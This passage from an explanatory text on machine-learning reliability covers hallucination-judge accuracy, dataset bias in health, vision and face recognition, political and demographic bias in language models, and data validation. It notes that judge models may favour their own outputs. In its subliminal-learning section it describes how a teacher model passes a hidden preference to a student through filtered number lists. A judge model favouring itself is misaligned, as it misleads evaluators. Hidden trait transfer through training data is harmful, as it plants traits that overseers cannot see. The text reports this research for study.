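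HalluHard's judge, which reads the sources, agreed with the human consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the decisions about content. On content, OpenAI's model with web search reached 84.9%, and SAFE, an older method that reads only the short excerpts in search results, reached 81.8%. But the ranking of the judges is uncertain, because the comparison used only about 120 claims from ten answers, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. All ten answers were on research questions, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about the accuracy of HalluHard's judge in law or medicine.

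A judge model may also favour its own output. This self-preference is one of the three results that Queen and Zou found had become stronger. It could matter for HalluHard, where an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models as well as their competitors. Checking a claim against a source probably leaves less room for favouritism than rating an essay's quality, but Fan and colleagues' comparison with human graders is too small to rule it out.

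Judge errors matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a judge misclassifies 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones. If 60% of a model's claims are unsupported, the judge will report 57.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 2% are unsupported, it will report 13.5%, and most of the hallucinations it finds will be false alarms. A judge that was accurate enough for older models can therefore greatly overstate the hallucination rate of better ones.

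## How bias enters a dataset and reaches a model's predictions

Most of the hallucinations described so far begin with a gap in what the model has learned. Dataset bias can cause errors even when a model has learned its training data accurately, because the data themselves are skewed.

### How a dataset becomes skewed

The simplest cause of dataset bias is uneven sampling. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined two sets of photographs that researchers used as benchmarks for face analysis. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one set and 86.2% of the other. A program that correctly classified 99% of the lighter faces and 70% of the darker ones would have scored 95% overall on the second set.

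The people who label the examples also shape the data. MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, doesn't record whether the people shown are men or women. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) inferred this from each picture's five captions. If any caption used the word "man" or "woman", they gave the picture that label, but they dropped pictures whose captions mentioned both. A picture of a woman whom all five writers called "a surfer" therefore has no label. If caption writers mention a surfer's sex more often for women than for men, women will make up too large a share of the labelled surfers, even if the photographs are a fair sample.

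Records can also contain the effects of past decisions. British police search photographs of people whom officers once detained, about 19 million images according to the Home Office. Black people make up about 4% of the population of England and Wales, but nearly 10% of the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory used, which cover Asian, Black and White people. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from police decisions, but they suggest that Black people are over-represented in the database, and only people in the database can become false matches. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

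### Health cost in place of health need

Sometimes nobody can directly measure what a model should predict, so its developers train it to predict something easier to measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

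The extra care was for patients with complex health needs. The algorithm had no measure of need, so it used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

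The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias arose because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Comparing average spending alone would have suggested the opposite disparity, because Black patients in the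 sample cost more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had more illnesses.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

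They then trained three new models on the hospital's own data. The models differed only in their target:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

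All three targets are defensible, and a team that looked only at predictive accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice.

Review by doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

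When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new target may still understate some needs, because a condition appears in the records only after it is diagnosed, and the Black patients at the hospital had fewer outpatient visits.

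Obermeyer and colleagues point to similar targets in other fields. Police data measure recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely officers watch each group. Hiring algorithms often predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which may be prejudiced.

### Why small groups count for little

Even a dataset with the right target can produce a model that works badly for some people. Training reduces the average loss over all examples, so a group's influence depends on its size. Suppose 95% of the examples come from group A and 5% from group B, and a change to the model removes 1 error per 100 cases in A but adds 10 per 100 in B. The overall error rate falls by 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 percentage points, so training to minimise total errors will favour the change.

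This trade-off arises when a model can't serve both groups equally well. A larger model may fit every training example from both groups, but it still has few examples from B to learn from and may do worse on people from B who weren't in the training data.

### Shortcuts that fail in new places

Minimizing average loss also favors shortcuts. Suppose a classifier has to separate waterbirds from land birds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the pictures. A rule that uses only the background scores 95% on test pictures from the same source and 0% on those where bird and background conflict. A rule that uses the bird's shape and is right 92% of the time, whatever the background, has a lower average score. In a new place where the background matches the bird only half the time, the background rule falls to 50% and the shape rule stays at 92%.

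In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) described a shortcut like this. They trained a model on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, one of which had a much higher rate of pneumonia. Its AUROC was 93% on new X-rays from the same two systems but 82% on X-rays from a third. The 82% figure is imprecise because few patients in the third system had pneumonia.

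A model of the same type could identify which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. It could therefore improve its score by predicting pneumonia wherever it was common. To test this explanation, the researchers drew training samples that differed only in how common the disease was at each site. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one site as at the other, the model scored better on new X-rays from those two sites but not on those from the third.

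Correcting a shortcut at one hospital may not correct it at the next. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models that diagnose disease from medical images used signs of patients' demographic characteristics as shortcuts. Existing methods for removing these shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings. A hospital that buys a "debiased" model would still need to test it on its own patients.

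### How a model can enlarge a skew

A model that reproduced the proportions in its training data would repeat their skew. Some models exaggerate the skew, because choosing the most likely label every time gives the highest accuracy. Suppose 70% of the ambiguous pictures of cooks carry the label "woman". A model that always answers "woman" raises that share to 100% in its predictions and gets 70% of the pictures right. A model that answers "woman" at random 70% of the time keeps the share at 70%, but gets only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% right.

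Zhao and colleagues measured this effect with imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they compared the shares of men and women in the training data with those in the model's predictions for new pictures. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training data and 84% in the predictions. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training data and 12% in the predictions.

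Across the 212 activities, the existing skew grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points. It grew by 3.6 points in a similar test on objects in MS-COCO. The results varied a lot, and the skew grew in only 46% of the activities. The models are also old, so the figures don't describe current systems, although the incentive to pick the most likely label remains.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct the predictions without retraining the model. Their procedure adjusts the model's scores across all the test pictures together to bring the share of men in each activity within five percentage points of the share in the training data. This reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, still below the 33% in the training data.

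*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, notes that reducing amplification removes only the bias that a model adds to what is already in its training set. Even a perfect correction would leave the original skew in place.

Amplification has causes besides picking the most likely label. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model's parameters, can give too much weight to weakly predictive features when training data are scarce. Selecting features more carefully reduced this bias without harming accuracy, but the paper also found other bias that could not be reduced without lowering accuracy.

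The amount of amplification also depends on the model and how long it trains. In the image experiments of *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), large models could amplify bias, but models that were too small could amplify it more. Amplification was heavy early in training when a person's group was easier to recognise than the class the model had to predict.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term for a gap in errors instead of a shift in labels. They compare one model trained on two groups together with two models, each trained on one group:

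amplification = gap in error with the shared model / gap in error with separate models

If the separate models have average errors of 10 and 12, and the shared model has errors of 9 and 15, the gap grows from 2 to 6 and the amplification is 3. Subramonian and colleagues show mathematically that amplification can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no shortcut. Stopping training early or penalising large parameters can reduce amplification, but making the model bigger doesn't always help. Their theory covers linear models, and they acknowledge that some mechanisms could differ in the nonlinear networks developers normally use.

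### Evidence from face recognition

Besides examining benchmarks, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The result is now dated, and guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person. The study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start measuring differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

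NIST reported that the resulting 2019 study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. When algorithms searched a database of 1.6 million US mugshots, they produced more false matches for African American women. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that this was not true of every algorithm, and that those that performed most equally across groups were also among the most accurate. Equal performance therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Some algorithms developed in Asia also showed no large gap between Asian and White faces when they compared pairs of photographs. This suggests that training data matter, although the study did not investigate causes.

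NIST now publishes continuing results for face recognition algorithms. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match, then compares the rates for groups defined by age, sex and region of birth, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Both people in each pair belong to the same group, which makes the test harder than comparing random strangers. Singal reported that gaps between groups persist in the latest results.

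False matches and missed matches tend to have different causes. According to NIST, false matches occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs from one group than to pairs from another. This can happen when the training data has too few images of the group with the higher scores. Missed matches depend more on the photography. A camera may point at the wrong angle for someone very tall or very short, or it may underexpose dark skin, in which case better lighting may help more than new training data.

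The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test for British police shows why testers should combine characteristics when they break down results. The high false match rate for Black subjects at a threshold of 0.8 came almost entirely from women, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The laboratory searched a database with about 30,000 police photographs for each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups, so an uneven database can't explain these gaps.

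Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the software then found 97.9% of the Asian subjects who were in the database, compared with 91.3% of the White subjects and 86.9% of the Black subjects. No single threshold in the test was best for every group on both false matches and correct matches.

The results are for an old version of the product. Biometric Update notes that the maker released it in 2020 and has updated the algorithm several times since. Slides by Grother of NIST, with results up to 2026, report broad and lasting accuracy gains across the industry and list the use of legacy algorithms as a risk.

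Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a facial recognition system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

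### What more data and different training can fix

More data helps if it fills a gap. Adding pictures of darker-skinned women can improve a model trained on too few of them. But more bird pictures collected in the same way would leave the shortcut just as accurate. Larger samples don't correct a wrong target either. Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in the health algorithm at one hospital, and its manufacturer found the same bias among millions of patients.

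Reweighting makes each example from a small group count for more. In the bird example, conflicting pictures make up 5% of the data, so a weight of 95/5 = 19 gives them the same total influence as the rest. The background rule then has a weighted accuracy of 50%, compared with 92% for the shape rule, so training is more likely to favor the shape rule.

Giving small groups more weight often fails with large neural networks, because they can classify most pictures by their background and memorise the exceptions. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so multiplying a small group's loss by 19 changes little. In experiments for *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that this weighting failed with very large models, while discarding examples from the large groups worked. Discarding examples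 leaves the model with less data to learn from.

Worst-group training changes the goal by calculating the average loss for each group and adjusting the model to reduce the highest one. The background rule gets every conflicting picture wrong, so its worst-group error is 100%, compared with 8% for the shape rule.

Memorisation can also make this method fail, since a model with almost no training loss has almost no loss left to reduce in any group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues solved this by stopping training early or penalising large parameters more heavily than usual, both of which limit memorisation. On two image tasks and one language task, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, while average accuracy stayed high.

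Both methods depend on knowing the groups. If nobody has noticed that a hospital prints a mark on its X-rays, a team can't give extra weight to the X-rays that lack it. Wrong labels also cause problems, because worst-group training will push the model to reproduce them if they account for most of a group's errors.

Balancing a dataset isn't enough to remove bias. It does stop a large group from dominating the average, and NIST's explanation of false matches gives a good reason to include more faces from under-represented groups. But Subramonian and colleagues' theory shows that a shared model can widen a gap even between groups of equal size. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women could also still use the setting as a shortcut if most of the women were pictured in kitchens and most of the men in garages. Balance would have helped least with the health algorithm. It already predicted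 costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and adding more Black patients to its training data would have given it more examples of what the health system spent on them, which was less than their illnesses required.

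## How training data bias shows in what language models write

The health algorithm gave each patient a score, which researchers could compare with the patient's illnesses. A language model writes about almost anything, and outsiders seldom know what text it was trained on. Researchers who want to trace a bias in a model's writing to its training data therefore mostly study models and corpora (large collections of text) that anyone can download.

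### What developers collect and what their filters remove

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some kinds of English hardly appear in it. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. This variety made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in the general corpora, and 0.0009% in one limited to educational text. The true shares are probably lower, because when native speakers checked a sample from the corpus C4, they found no recognisable features of it in more than half of the documents that the software had flagged. Many of these were lists of search terms and artists' names.

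Filters make the shortage of African American Language in training data worse. C4 comes in two versions, one of which excludes documents containing words on a block list. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the list removes about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as African American Language. Most of the 16 filters they tested were also more likely to keep mainstream English. Some of the remaining African American Language text is song lyrics or posts by corporate accounts, so a model learns little about how its speakers talk from day to day.

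The choice of filter affects how many mentions of people remain in the training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares seven filtering strategies by counting the mentions of named people from different demographic groups that each one removes from Common Crawl samples. Of two filters meant to select for quality, one removed about a third or more of these mentions and the other less than a fifth.

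### From political text to political answers

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines political bias in the training dataset C4 across 15 topics. The researchers had language models take on several political viewpoints and rate documents accordingly. C4 leaned left on social topics such as abortion and gender equality but was fairly balanced on economic ones.

They then compared the corpus with the answers of language models. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, gives the correlation between the corpus's stance and the model's as 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 15 topics, these figures are very imprecise. The true correlation for Llama could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.83, and the figure for Gemma could easily be due to chance. Gemma took the same side as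 the corpus on 12 of the 15 topics, but the corpus was supportive on 12 topics, so a model that approved of everything would have matched it just as often.

You et al. also fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) and concluded that political bias in web text can carry over into a model's output. Fine-tuning can show that a model can pick up a leaning from text, but not that Llama and Gemma got their existing leanings from C4.

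*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose training data was known. Only 4% to 7% of the sampled pretraining documents leaned left or right, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by at least 2.3 to 1. The software that labelled the documents mistook neutral articles for left-leaning ones more often than for right-leaning ones, which may have inflated the ratio. In a separate count, news sources also leaned left overall, though less strongly.

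Across eight policy areas, the stances in the training data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.87. Ceron and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish causality. The corpora's stances also correlate with each other at up to 0.99, so a model's answers would match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as they match its own training data.

Better evidence comes from changing the training data and measuring how the model's output changes. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched CulturaX, an open corpus, for Chinese state media. About 1.6% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those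 sites would have left most of them in the corpus.

The researchers then continued pretraining an older open model, Llama 2 13B, on one of three sets of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web text. After standard post-training in English, they asked the models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. All three sets made the answers more favourable to the government, so comparing answers only before and after training on propaganda would have overstated its effect. The scripted news still had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time.

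This is much stronger evidence of transfer than a correlation, although it comes from a model that had seen little Chinese before. Commercial models can complete distinctive phrases from state media, and they describe China's institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, but this evidence is still indirect.

### What post-training adds

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) argue that geopolitical bias begins in post-training. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of seven small open models by having each choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a series of invented disputes. In one dispute, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace.

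Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training, but afterwards the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. But with only seven models, a pattern this consistent could arise by chance, and Qwen was the only one that ended up clearly pro-China.

The title of Bladon and Bent's paper goes further than the evidence. They acknowledge that pretrained models may have preferences that their test doesn't detect. Ceron and colleagues found that pretrained models answered inconsistently but already leaned in much the same direction as the later versions. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, the effect of extra pretraining survived post-training. Pretraining can therefore give a model a leaning, which post-training may strengthen, make more consistent or reverse.

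### Training on text that models wrote

Developers increasingly use models to write training data, so one model's bias can become part of another's data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this bias inheritance in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write biased text, mixed it with real text, and fine-tuned the same model on mixtures that were 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% model-written.

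Li and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes six types of bias. The bias is either contextual, arising from background information, or contrastive, arising from a direct comparison between groups. In each case, the text can mention one group characteristic, mention several, or only imply them through a person's name.

The researchers tested the models on ten tasks. When the models identified people's professions from short biographies, every type and amount of biased text raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women. Recommended salaries rose for both, but usually more for men. On tasks about prejudice, such as detecting misogyny, even small amounts of biased text did harm. On less closely related tasks, such as detecting hate speech, mixtures with 10% or 20% biased text often improved performance. Repeating the process for several rounds widened the gaps between groups and eventually reduced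 accuracy for everyone.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the bias the researchers added, because a larger share of biased text also meant a smaller share of real text. They also included biographies that a model wrote without being told to be biased, and these produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. The number of biographies of each gender does not explain the results either, since Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most of the professions.

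The effect also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased ones and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the resulting data, the salaries it recommended fell for men and rose for women. They suggest that post-training had already made the model favour historically under-represented groups, and that the new data strengthened this tendency.

They tried three remedies:

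| Remedy | How it works | Where it helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Puts a note before the text that it may contain bias | Gender bias and classification, especially with 50% model-written text |
| Masking | Replaces words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder | Openly stated bias, with 5% model-written text |
| Extra loss term | Penalises differences between the model's internal representations of real and model-written text | Classification, with 5% or 10% model-written text that differed greatly from the real text |

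All three reduced the harm on average, but none worked well for every task and type of bias. Masking can't remove a stereotype that the text conveys without naming a group, so a team would need to know what kind of bias it had before choosing a remedy.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Model-written data can also pass on a preference that no reader could find in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

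1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this works only if teacher and student share a base model or have very similar ones. This is probably because the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher tends to produce, and a student with the same parameters can imitate those digits by making similar internal changes, which also affect what it writes about animals. In a different model, the same digits would have no such connection. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when researchers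 excluded the tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions.

The effect is fragile in open models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's parameters and leaving the originals unchanged. Transfer was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, Qwen named wolves in 9% of its replies before training and 50% afterwards, but in only 13% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training.

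These results make accidental transfer seem less likely in practice, but it's unclear whether that holds for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which method that service uses.

### Direct questions, open-ended writing and other languages

Models now do better when a test asks about prejudice openly. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that show a gap between such tests and more realistic tasks. In one study, models that passed explicit bias tests still relied on stereotypes when they compared two candidates. In another, bias was negligible in answers to benchmark questions but pronounced in advice on salary negotiations.

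Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025), in *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, tested longer writing with DebateBias-8K, which has 8,400 prompts in seven languages. Each prompt asks for a debate about women's rights, economic development, terrorism or religion between an expert from a "modern" group and one from a "stereotyped" group. The model chooses a group for each role from a list of five: Western, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans. Four models, most of them from 2024, wrote about 100,000 debates.

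In English debates on terrorism, the models gave the stereotyped role to Arabs between 89% and 99.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. They nearly always gave Western groups the modern role in debates on women's rights and religion.

The prompt requires the model to choose a stereotyped group, so these figures don't show how often a model would introduce a stereotype unasked. Saeed and colleagues didn't ask the same models direct questions, so their study can't measure the gap between the two kinds of test. The study does show which group each model associates with a topic when it has to choose one.

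Saeed and colleagues conclude that bias grows sharply in less widely used languages, but their results support this mainly for economic development. In debates on that topic, GPT-4o gave Africans the stereotyped role 58% of the time in English and 77% in Nigerian Pidgin. In debates on terrorism, it gave Arabs the stereotyped role about as often in Swahili as in English, and less often in Pidgin. The largest change they highlight is that GPT-4o chose Africans for the modern role in 3% of terrorism debates in English and 65% in Swahili, which is hardly evidence of a stronger stereotype against Africans.

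Language also matters when requests are more realistic. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) uses 36,000 requests to write about American and Chinese political issues. The language of the request had a larger influence on responses about China-related issues, while the model's country of origin better predicted differences in responses about American governance and foreign policy, and testing only in English would miss much of this variation.

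### Bias in hiring decisions

Hiring tests can isolate the effect of a name by keeping everything else in an application the same. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job advertisements. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models assessed one candidate at a time, answering "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a telephone interview.

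GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2023 model tested, approved applications with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. In a field experiment with human recruiters at large American companies, the gap was 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

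Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after post-training, and they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

Keita and colleagues found a bias in the other direction when they asked about pay. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping experience, education and skills the same, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether the model played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. A model that passes an interview test could still recommend lower pay for women.

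### Bias, test effects and true frequencies

Some of that pay gap came from wording. The male résumés used phrases such as "technical lead" and the female ones phrases such as "people manager", which an employer might reasonably value differently. In a second experiment with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. When the models acted as a senior expert, they had a detectable effect in only one of four models.

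The form of a question can also make a model seem biased. Bladon and Bent asked each question in reverse too, because a model that named a country as "more justified" should not also name it as "less justified". Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed a strict test of this consistency across models and languages, and they based their main results on those. A study that asked each question only one way could easily mistake a habit of choosing certain words for a political preference.

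Accurate associations are harder to judge. If nine out of ten nurses in a country are women, a model that makes most of the nurses in its stories women is reflecting the facts. Men earn more than women on average in many occupations, so a higher salary estimate for a man may be a good prediction of what employers would pay him. It becomes unfair when an employer uses the estimate to decide what to offer, much as an accurate forecast of health costs became unfair when hospitals used it to decide who needed care. For political opinions, there is no agreed frequency to compare a model's output with, such as a correct share of web pages that should support a tax rise.

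But true frequencies can't explain all of the results. The facts about economic development are the same in English and Nigerian Pidgin, but GPT-4o's choice of group changed with the language. The qualifications of Gao and colleagues' invented candidates were also the same for every model, yet GPT-3.5 favored the White names and many later models favored the Black ones.

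## Checking data and pipelines before release

The bias in the health algorithm came from the hospital's spending records, which existed before anyone trained a model on them. A team can therefore first catch such a problem by checking the data. It also has to check the pipeline, the chain of programs that collects the data, trains the model and delivers its predictions.

### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

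A programmer who writes a function that adds 20% tax can write a test that checks that 100 becomes 120. Nobody can write down in advance which patients will fall ill next year, which is why a model is used to predict it. A learned system's behaviour also depends on data, so it can change even when nobody has changed the code.

Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, compare training to compiling, the step that turns a programmer's source code into a program that a computer can run. In machine learning, the source consists of both code and data, so both need tests. They drew up 28 tests from experience with Google's own systems, seven in each of four groups:

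- Data: for example, whether inputs match written expectations, whether each input is worth its cost, and whether private information is protected.
- Model: for example, whether a simpler model would do as well, how quickly the model goes out of date, and whether it works on every important slice.
- Infrastructure: for example, whether the whole pipeline runs from start to finish, and whether operators can quickly go back to the previous model.
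- Monitoring: for example, whether live inputs still match expectations, and whether predictions have become worse.

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the documented results, and a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest group total. A team that automates all seven data tests, five model tests and four infrastructure tests, but runs only one monitoring test by hand, scores 0.5. Breck and colleagues write that a score of 1 or less may mean serious holes in reliability, and that a score above 3 is appropriate for mission-critical systems.

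They chose the lowest total because they consider all four groups essential, and with an average, excellent data tests could make up for having no monitoring. But a team can do a lot of useful work without raising its score. Each test also counts the same, although a privacy leak and a slow server rarely do equal harm.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. One team discovered a file with a thousand lines of untested code that created its model's inputs. Another ran a global service but had no way to tell if predictions were poor in a single country. A team working on speech said its system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers", but had not considered whether it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Several teams assumed that the larger service supplying their data would detect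 any problems, though that service might have had different requirements.

These interviews show that a checklist can find gaps even at an experienced company, but they don't establish that a higher score leads to fewer failures, because Breck and colleagues calibrated the scale against internal systems and general impressions of them. Teams that used only images or audio felt that many of the data tests didn't apply to them.

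### Comparing each batch with a schema

Errors in the input data can cancel out the benefits of a better algorithm, as Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. Data validation looks for such errors automatically, using a schema, a list of what each field may contain. It works roughly like this:

1. A program calculates statistics for each field in the training data, such as its type, its range, the share of missing values and how often each category occurs.
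2. It turns these into a draft schema, which people correct using what they know about the subject. Breck and colleagues suggest that they could also write down their expectations first, so that the statistics don't influence them.
3. For each new batch, the program calculates the same statistics and flags missing values, unknown categories, values outside the range and shifted distributions.
4. Someone decides whether the data are wrong or the schema is out of date.

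One way to measure a shift is to take the largest change in any category's share. If emergency cases rise from 20% to 35% of admissions and no other category changes by more, the shift is 15 percentage points. The team has to choose how large a shift should trigger an alert. If the limit is too low, so many alerts will be false alarms that people stop reading them.

Several checks are necessary because a single one can miss an error such as a change of unit. Breck and colleagues give the example of a rule that an adult's height must be between one and ten feet. Suppose a model was trained on heights in feet, with an average of 5.6, and a software update makes some clinics send metres instead. The average height from those clinics is now 1.7, which the model treats as 1.7 feet, about the length of a newborn baby. The rule doesn't catch the error because 1.7 is between one and ten.

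| Check | All clinics switch to metres | One clinic in twenty switches |
|---|---|---|
| Field is filled in | No alert | No alert |
| Height is between 1 and 10 | No alert | No alert |
| Height is between 4 and 7.5 | Alert on every record | Alert on 5% of records |
| Overall average is within 10% of 5.6 | Alert (average 1.7) | No alert (average 5.4) |
| Each clinic's average is within 10% of 5.6 | Alert for every clinic | Alert for one clinic |

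The narrower range works well here, but it also flags adults who really are shorter than four feet. If the team deletes flagged records automatically, it will remove those people from the data and create a new bias.

The same error can arise inside the team's own pipeline. Suppose the training program converts metres to feet, but a separate program that prepares the live inputs does not. This is training-serving skew, a difference between how a system calculates an input in training and in use. To find it, engineers can record a sample of live inputs, match each one with the same case in the training data, and count the fields that differ. The values should be identical. If engineers can't match individual cases, they can compare averages, ranges and shares of missing values. Breck and colleagues call this check perhaps the most important of their tests and the least implemented, even though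 skew had caused failures for many teams.

Validation compares new data with old data or with people's expectations, so it can miss a flaw that was there from the beginning. The hospital's cost records could have passed every check in the table because they were accurate, even though they measured the wrong thing.

### Finding wrong labels

A schema can reject the label "tigre" as an unknown category, but it can't detect that a picture of a tiger is labeled "cheetah". *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for such mistakes in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Its method, confident learning, uses a model's predictions to select labels for people to check.

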